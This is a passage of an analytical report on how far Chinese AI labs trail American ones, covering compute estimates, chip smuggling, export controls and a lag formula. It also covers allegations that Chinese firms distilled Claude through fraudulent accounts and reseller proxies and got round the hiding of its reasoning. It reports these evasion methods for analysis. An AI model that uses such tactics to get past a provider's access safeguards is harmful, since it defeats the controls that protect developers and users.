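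If the same weakness appears in other fields, Chinese systems are further from AGI than their scores on familiar tests suggest. Twenty hours is only about half a working week, though, so even the American results provide little evidence about jobs that last for months.

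## Chips and the other inputs

Test scores measure existing models. To judge how fast China can build better ones, analysts look at the inputs, above all compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Published estimates of US compute range from five to 16 times China's, and they differ mostly because analysts count different chips. On simple assumptions, even a ratio of 16 would put China only about a year behind.

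### How analysts count a country's chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. The rule in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is to divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips, so it probably overstates what Chinese chips can do, since their software is less mature.

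Analysts usually start with chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes sales estimates built from earnings reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage. Epoch AI counts as Chinese-owned the chips it infers went to companies based in China, including Huawei's own chips and most of the models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export controls. By this count, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

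Customs records show where chips go, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Satellite images of data centres provide a check on estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to follow one site in Inner Mongolia. Researchers count the cooling towers on each building to estimate how much power the equipment inside can draw. Blurred colours on the fans show that they are turning, which suggests that the building is in use. The researchers then estimate the site's computing power from its electrical power and what they know of the available chips and their efficiency. By August 2026 three buildings appeared to be running, with 170 megawatts of computing equipment and chips equivalent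 in computing power to about 81,000 H100s. This method misses sites that nobody has identified. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that figures for verified Chinese systems are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its infrastructure.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales in China. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations allege went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The median estimates are about 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second. The combined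 estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate is a guess. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggled chips, 100,000 confirmed chips imply 400,000 in total, but only 125,000 if they find 80 percent. Trade statistics at least show a discrepancy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

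Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. A podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes renting as their largest source of American chips. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data each, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model. A count of chips by owner leaves rented chips out of China's total and adds them to the American total if an American company owns them.

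### From five times to sixteen

The figure of 16 also comes from 80,000 Hours, but the episode mentions it in passing without a calculation. It is most likely based on who owns the compute. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI held about 3 percent. Dividing the six companies' combined 74 percent by China's 5 percent gives about 15, and smaller American owners could easily account for the difference.

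Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 8 percent and cut the ratio to about nine. At the low end, *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discusses a fivefold American advantage. It cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions raise the cost of compute in China by around 60 percent. If Chinese companies would otherwise pay American prices, these figures imply that their spending bought about a sixth as much compute as American companies' spending did.

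| What the figure covers | US advantage |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, basis not stated | 16 times |
| Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggling | About 15 times |
| The same, with the median smuggling estimate | About 9 times |
| Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | About 7 times |
| AI Futures Project | 5 times |

The best estimate is that the United States has seven to nine times as much chip capacity within its borders as China does, and counting rented capacity would lower that ratio. The middle three rows of the table all use Epoch AI's data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

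80,000 Hours also says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. This measures production, while the table shows how much computing power each side has. China has far more than its factories could supply because it buys, smuggles and rents American chips.

### What one laboratory can use

No company trains a model on a whole country's chips. Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, and the AI Futures Project notes that the United States and China both divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. The gap between individual companies can therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between their countries. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

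China's largest AI data centre, Horinger, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore have the equivalent of more than a million H100s. If the median smuggling estimate is right, China's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about two million H100s. A government that pooled all of those chips would have had about three times as much compute as xAI alone.

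Even a single company's total compute is a poor guide to any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about a tenth of it on the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and the production of training data. A company with few chips can still do one large run, but it can test fewer ideas beforehand.

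### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that it would make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. In total computing power, that is 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power on average. Chinese rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba compete with Huawei for the same scarce parts.

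The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before an American ban in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, only about 240,000 would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half would use a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese-made stacks, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

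Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its newest system was due to link 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. However, traffic between distant chips in such a large system has to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the work. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's best chip moves as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's, although it does less than a third as much arithmetic. Running models often depends on memory speed, so Huawei's position there is somewhat better than the 4 percent suggests.

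Training is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but that major bottlenecks remained.

Newer Chinese reports are more positive. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, reported in October that iFlytek had built its Spark-X2.6 model entirely on domestic computing infrastructure. It also cited domestic media reports that a team in Shenzhen had used Ascend chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Success at that stage doesn't show that the same chips could have trained the model from scratch.

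Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a bolder claim by Meituan, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were about as powerful as the average Ascend from 2026, the cluster was equivalent to about 30,000 H100s, or less than 3 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. The claim, if true, shows that China can train a large model without American chips, but not that it can do so at the largest American scale.

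### American chips and the November rule

Export controls have changed often, and some changes have loosened them. In January 2026, the United States approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which does about as much arithmetic as the H100 but has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would also be about 1.5 times the computing power of China's entire stock of chips at the end of 2025.

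But to protect domestic manufacturers, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the chip. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards are meant mainly for games and design, and fall just under the limits in the export rules.

Washington then restricted chip rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that providers of advanced American chips abroad need a licence for any arrangement with a Chinese company that exceeds the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s. At the usual eight chips a server, the 300 servers in Malaysia would have been well over that limit. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying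 American companies. Moonshot had reportedly just scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

The same report, citing anonymous sources, describes delays at two Chinese companies. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. It had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas compute would stretch the usual six months between its major models to 12 or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

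The rule probably didn't cause Z.ai's original delay. One source attributed that delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation of their models. Existing providers had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences, so existing rentals didn't have to stop in November. The reports are better evidence of how much these companies depend on foreign compute than of the rule's effects so far.

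They also fit an argument in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than any single training run. A company short of chips can concentrate those it has on one important model, but it will then have fewer for experiments, for customers and for starting the next model on time.

### From a compute ratio to a lag

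A simple formula shows how much delay a given shortage of chips might cause. It assumes that a model's ability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor g each year in both countries and that the United States has R times as much as China. The lag L is the time American effective compute took to grow R-fold:

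gᴸ = R, so L = ln R / ln g

As an illustration, take the ratio of 16 and assume that hardware grows five times a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Then g = 15, and:

L = ln 16 / ln 15 ≈ 1.02 years

If the US has 16 times as much computing power and effective compute doubles about every three months, China would be about 12 months behind. 80,000 Hours says researchers expect a lag of about 13 months from computing power alone. The lag grows with the logarithm of the American advantage, so a large shortage of chips produces a fairly short delay. Doubling the advantage from 16 to 32 would add only about three months.

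The observed lag is shorter than the calculated one. Epoch AI's capability index puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, and CAISI estimated eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Part of the difference may come from the ratio, since R = 7 gives a lag of about nine months. The calculated lag also depends on the growth rate.

| Assumed yearly growth in effective compute | R = 5 | R = 7 | R = 16 |
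|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2.5 times, algorithms 3 times | 10 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Hardware 5 times, algorithms 3 times | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Hardware 5 times, algorithms 60 times | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The hardware rate of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and is the growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold. Leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, so a rate of five is only slightly high for a frontier company.

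The algorithm rate is much less certain. The rate of 60 comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong forum post about how fast the compute needed to match an existing result is falling. This is the relevant rate for a follower, which only has to match what others have already achieved. One participant in the discussion thinks 60 is too high and 3 too low. At R = 16, a rate of 10 would give a lag of eight and a half months, close enough to what CAISI measured that no other explanation would be needed.

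Shared research is one reason a follower can progress so fast. Much of a leader's compute goes into finding out what works, and a follower that learns this from papers or published models can skip many of the failed experiments. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for its final training run, while the follower has 6.25 units and uses 20 percent of them, or 1.25, for its own. The leader's final run then uses 8 times as much compute as the follower's, instead of 16 times, and the lag falls from 12 months to 9.

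Chinese companies may also use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips, and scarcity gives all Chinese companies a reason to save compute. Being k times as efficient divides R by k, so a company twice as efficient as its American rivals would gain about three months. Distillation could close much of the remaining difference, though Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that it doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

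The formula also assumes that ability depends on compute alone and that the ratio stays constant, and either of these more basic assumptions could be wrong. If American hardware grew fivefold a year and Chinese hardware fourfold, the lag would lengthen by about a month each year. The observed lag also has errors, and is probably somewhat shorter than the true one.

Chip counts are therefore useful for judging how fast China can advance relative to the United States, and for estimating how much a new export rule might set it back. They can't show how capable its models are now. With ratios from five to 16 and the growth rates in the table, the formula gives a lag of anywhere from three to 17 months, a much wider range than the tests give. Chip counts also can't show whether China has AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. The United States has several times as much compute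 as China and, by the stricter definitions, hasn't built AGI either.

### Electricity, talent and data

Some people expect China's other strengths to let it overtake the United States despite its shortage of chips. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, answers three versions of this argument. She asks whether each advantage would matter if American companies slowed down for a while, so her conclusions apply more to the next few years than to the long run.

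China's case is strongest on electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States, and an expert named Miller told TIME that energy is the AI input in which America is least competitive. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, that China has less per person than the United States, and that power can't replace missing chips. The per-person figure isn't very relevant, because a data centre needs spare capacity on its local grid. Her point about chips is much better, because China will run out of chips long before it runs out of power for them. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so at the same efficiency Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, roughly what two large nuclear reactors produce.

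That could change after 2030. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum discussion, sees a serious chance that China will then overtake the United States in both compute and frontier AI. China might by then be able to build the advanced lithography machines it can't buy now, and power shortages could be limiting the United States. Epoch AI also expects China to have its own machines only after 2030. Even with optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 will be at most 18 percent of the output it estimates for Nvidia in 2028.

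Supporters of the Chinese case can point out that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China. Some prominent researchers have returned from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017.

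Qian answers with a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them still did. She adds that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and that researchers there have less compute for trying out ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

Her study and Stanford's figure describe different people. Researchers who had settled in America by 2019 may stay there even as fewer new ones arrive, so China's position could improve slowly without many well-known researchers returning. But to offset a 16-fold disadvantage in compute through talent, Chinese researchers would need algorithms 16 times as efficient as the American ones. They would also have to keep their methods secret, which is hard because most Chinese companies publish their best models.

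China's surveillance system and largely closed internet give Chinese organisations material that foreigners can't collect, which is the basis for the argument that China has an advantage in data. However, Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content. Services such as WeChat also block other companies' crawlers, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another. Laboratories in both countries therefore train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. This objection is weaker for Tencent, which owns WeChat and also builds models, although private messages may be of little use for teaching a model mathematics or programming.

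The kind of data that matters has also changed. Qian cites an estimate that post-training would use 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. Pre-training, the stage that uses huge amounts of raw text, would fall from 67 percent to 7 percent over the same period. Post-training needs specialised material, such as expert solutions and simulated tasks that a program can grade. Qian says China's industry for producing this material is at a very early stage compared with America's, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of it.

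## Whether Chinese laboratories can lead as well as follow

A lag of six or eight months is a guide to how long after the United States China will have AGI only if whatever keeps the lag short continues to work. American officials say that much of what keeps it short is copying.

### What a short lag assumes

The argument from a short lag to closeness has three premises:

1. The best Chinese systems reach each level of measured ability some months after the best American ones.
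2. American systems are on course to reach AGI.
3. Chinese companies can keep up this pace all the way to AGI.

Tests and indexes support the first premise well. The second is a forecast about American companies, and the third depends on where Chinese gains come from. Chinese companies do their own research, but they also read American papers, use American chips and, by many accounts, train on the outputs of American models.

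The third premise could still hold even if Chinese laboratories rely on American models. A company that copies the leader every few months will reach AGI a few months late, provided it can keep copying. It will get stuck if American companies cut off its access, stop advancing, or build AGI and use it only internally, because nobody can copy a model they can't query. Internal-only use is plausible, since Anthropic already restricts access to its Mythos models.

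It therefore matters both whether Chinese companies have trained on American outputs and how far they would have got without them. There is much less evidence on the second question.

### How distillation passes on abilities

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a set of probabilities. A company that distils its own model can give the student the teacher's full probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, and trains the student to find that text more likely by reducing a quantity called the loss:

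loss = −[ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂) + … + ln p(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigned to each one, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1 percent adds 4.6 to the loss. Once training raises its probability to 50 percent, it adds 0.7.

Distillation mostly reduces the searching needed to find good answers. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts will need about that many to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a teacher model that succeeds nine times in ten will usually supply one on the first try.

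In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek measured how much a weaker model gains by learning from a stronger one. Its researchers trained one copy of a mid-sized Qwen model by trial and error and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first scored 47 percent on a high-school mathematics competition, and the second scored 72.6 percent. Such training helps most when the weaker model is well behind the stronger one. The researchers added that progress beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger starting models and more trial and error.

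The student also learns only from what the teacher writes down. If the teacher refuses to produce a working cyberattack, the student gets no example of one and may learn to refuse as well. If the teacher hides its reasoning, the student gets the answer to a problem but not the false starts and checks that led to it. On long tasks, a student that makes a mistake halfway through may reach a situation that never came up in the teacher's successful runs, so it has no example of how to recover. Companies can fill such gaps with their own training, and distillation is rarely the only training a model gets.

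### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It acknowledged that laboratories routinely and legitimately distil their own models, but objected to the unauthorised access.

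OpenAI made a similar accusation early in the year. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect such campaigns, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. That month, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

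Anthropic's next report, in September, gave much larger figures. The table takes its February figures from AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* and its later ones from NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

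| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total in these accounts |
| Alibaba | Not among the three accused | Over 151 million, May to July |

These volumes are large enough to matter, since DeepSeek's own experiment needed only about 800,000 examples. But the volumes don't match how good the companies' models are. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges in February, yet few analysts would rank it far below MiniMax.

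Anthropic said that in some of the later exchanges, Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the replies as the work of Kimi and DeepSeek. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Both companies then allegedly got around the protection meant to hide Claude's reasoning and extracted it from some of these conversations. If so, hiding the reasoning was a weaker barrier to copying than American companies had intended.

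The forwarding could also affect measurements of Chinese models, because someone who rated Kimi through Moonshot's own service might sometimes have been rating Claude. The reported allegations concern customers, not benchmark runs, and the problem can't arise when an evaluator runs published weights on its own servers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, so outsiders have to trust its count and its identification of who was behind the accounts, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The details are specific enough to make large-scale use of Claude likely, but outsiders can't tell from them how much of a finished model's ability came from Claude.

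Beijing called the American accusations unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The article includes no separate reply from the companies. NDTV Profit, citing The Information, reports that China has opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the forwarding of sensitive user queries. Such investigations would not require anyone to admit that the companies had copied Claude.

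DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by those models. The reply concerned R1 and did not address the 2026 allegations.

### The American agencies' statement

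On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which went further than the companies had. The three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, called distillation the core of the six firms' development strategy, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

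The agencies alleged that the companies bought access through grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium accounts among teams of developers, and switched routes when a provider blocked them. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also said that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

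The agencies' account of which models DeepSeek copied is less convincing. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek couldn't have used them to train the original R1, which shook the stock markets. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the stated period ended. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they didn't say so.

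The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fable 5's outputs could have improved the last weeks of training, but Moonshot must have built most of the model before those outputs existed. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so not every model on the list is evidence of illicit access.

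The weakest step in the agencies' argument is the inference that distillation must be "core" to how the companies build models because the campaigns are so large and sophisticated. A company might equally spend heavily on distillation because it is a cheap way to improve a model it could have built anyway. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of how much worse the model would have been without the American data, and the agencies do not give one for any of the companies.

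Their argument about money is stronger. They call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a broader criticism in February 2025, saying that DeepSeek seemed to have counted only the final round of training (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek had disclosed in its V3 paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

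### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee reached an even stronger conclusion in their joint report, published on 20 November. Its third finding is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

On this point the committees mostly repeat others. Their foreword credits federal investigations with discovering the proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and lists the September advisory among their sources. The documents they gathered came from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Those companies use Chinese models, so they can explain why the models are popular but have no special knowledge of how Chinese engineers trained them. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, and the report has a classified annex,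 so the committees may have better evidence than they published, but readers can't assess it. The advisory, the report and Anthropic's posts shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

In April, the China committee had described the same companies differently. In a draft report quoted by The Straits Times, it said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had "prioritized lightweight, compute-efficient models" over copying the huge systems of American companies. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can design an efficient model and then train it partly on Claude's answers.

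Yeni Şafak's November report, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, also notes the committees' concern that American data-labelling firms supply training data to Chinese developers, a form of dependence that involves no fraud. If Chinese companies rely on purchased American expertise as well as on American models, blocking distillation would remove only part of the American help.

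Judging by their recommendations, the committees think distillation works. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they want a national open-weight programme that would give American developers "lawful access" to frontier models for training.

### Kimi K3 and the cyber gap

In July, Kimi K3 did much worse on cyberattack tests than its general scores suggested. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on another model's answers, might explain the gap. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but very little offensive hacking. The British and American institutes had switched off such filters when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that a model trained on Claude's answers could hardly have seen.

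The explanation fits how distillation works, but it is the outlet's own inference, and the institutes didn't examine Moonshot's training data. Kimi K3 was also well behind in research-level mathematics, a subject that Anthropic has no reason to block. Its failures on the simulated network might come from trouble with long tasks in general, or Moonshot might have put less effort into hacking.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is harder to explain with this theory. The agencies accused Z.ai of large-scale distillation too, yet in Anthropic's own tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks almost as often as the restricted Mythos Preview. A ban on hacking outputs evidently didn't stop Z.ai from acquiring the skill, whether through its own training or some other way. The theory would be more persuasive if several Chinese models were far behind on blocked subjects but only slightly behind on equally hard subjects that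 American companies allow.

### What Chinese laboratories have contributed

Other companies have adopted ideas from DeepSeek's papers, including a way to save memory. As a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. In long conversations, this information takes up a lot of a chip's memory. In its 2024 paper on its V2 model, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses this information. The company reported that V2 needed 93 percent less memory for this purpose than its previous model.

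Another is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts. The usual approach needed a second model to judge how well each attempt was going. In a paper on mathematics from February 2024, DeepSeek replaced it with a comparison among the model's own answers, called group relative policy optimization:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

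Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Aᵢ is then about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, so training shifts the model toward the two right answers.

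DeepSeek then applied the method to a large model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The experimental model's score on a high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. This model, R1-Zero, is the best evidence that a Chinese laboratory can produce reasoning ability without examples to imitate, although the starting model had read some AI-written text on the web. Other researchers could test the method, and a group at Berkeley soon reproduced the basic effect on a simple number puzzle. Mistral in France and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States later used versions of it on their own models. American companies with closed models don't publish enough to show whether they use it.

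DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI did not publish its methods, so DeepSeek, though second to develop the ability, was the first to explain publicly how to achieve it. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* also credits DeepSeek with being the first to give free users a model that reasons before it answers.

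The scale of Chinese models also limits what copying can explain. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. If its 23 million alleged exchanges with Claude in 2026 averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 115 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of that amount. Kimi K3 is a later and stronger model and probably needed at least as much text. Moonshot still had to gather the data, design the model and keep thousands of chips working together. Claude's contribution matters more than its small share suggests, though, because a little excellent material late in training can greatly change a model's behaviour.

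Chinese companies lead in one category, open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of them and found that the best Chinese model overtook the best American one in December 2024 and that China had kept the lead. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese open models 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million times for American ones. In February, 70 percent of new models adapted from open ones were based on Chinese models.

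Downloads are a poor measure of originality, however. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are far from the frontier, account for about three-quarters of downloads, and automated systems inflate the count. Price matters too, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, as Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. The leading American companies also keep their best models closed, so China's lead is over their weaker models and those of smaller developers.

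Cursor's use of Kimi is stronger evidence that Chinese laboratories can lead. The company built Composer 2, its coding model, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so an American company with plenty of choice judged a Chinese model the best available foundation for a demanding product. Abilities now pass from China to the United States as well as the other way. But Cursor was choosing among models it could alter, and Kimi K2.5 was not the most capable model in the world.

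### Hassabis's judgement and how it has aged

In a January 2026 CNBC podcast interview quoted by Neowin, Hassabis said that Chinese companies were "maybe" only "a matter of months behind". He thought they had shown that they could get very close to the frontier, but not that they could "innovate something new" that went beyond it. His example of such an innovation was the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017.

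The first half of his judgement has held. Estimates since then have mostly put the general lag at about four to nine months. The second half has also held if it means that no Chinese company has built the world's most capable general model. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in July 2026, but it had dropped to ninth by September, and an American model still led the firm's index in November.

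It is harder to judge whether Chinese laboratories have led in ideas than whether they have led in overall ability. The transformer is a very high standard, and it's debatable whether any American company has met it since 2017 either. DeepSeek's contributions are smaller, but they are real advances that foreign laboratories have adopted. Chinese companies seem to have advanced parts of AI research without surpassing the best models in overall ability. Demis Hassabis, who runs the competitor Google DeepMind, has been consistently unimpressed. In February 2025 he saw no "silver bullet technologies" in DeepSeek's work.

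The transformer weakens the link Hassabis draws between invention and leadership. Google published the design, but OpenAI used it to build the model that made chatbots famous. If the next important idea also appears in a paper, Chinese companies can use it within months. But if an American company keeps it secret, they may have to discover it themselves, and Hassabis's question of whether they can becomes decisive.

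DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, explain the lack of Chinese breakthroughs differently. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Hassabis blamed "mindset" more than technological limits. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years below 20 percent, because of the difference in computing infrastructure. Lin's explanation seems at least as good, since Chinese laboratories can run fewer experiments. More chips would lead to more original work if he is right, but would mainly help the laboratories copy faster if Hassabis is.

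### Observations that would settle it

American companies' efforts to stop others from copying their models may help show how much Chinese laboratories depend on them. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic has strengthened its detection of copying and by default shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning. With Fable 5.1 it also stopped new accounts from altering the text that comes before the reasoning, and it may ask users from restricted countries to prove their identity. If Chinese progress depends heavily on Claude and its rivals, the lag should grow once these measures work.

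The size of the growth would show how deep the dependence goes. Let s be the share of their former pace that Chinese companies can sustain without American outputs, and assume that the American frontier keeps moving steadily. After t years without access, the lag in months would be:

lag = starting lag + 12 × (1 − s) × t

| Share of pace that survives | Lag after one year, starting from 7 months |
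|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months |
| 90% | About 8 months |
| 50% | 13 months |
| None | 19 months |

Measurement error would hide the difference between the top two rows, but a lag of 13 months would be easy to detect. A lag that stayed near seven months would be good evidence of independence only if the restrictions had worked, and the transfer stations exist to get around them.

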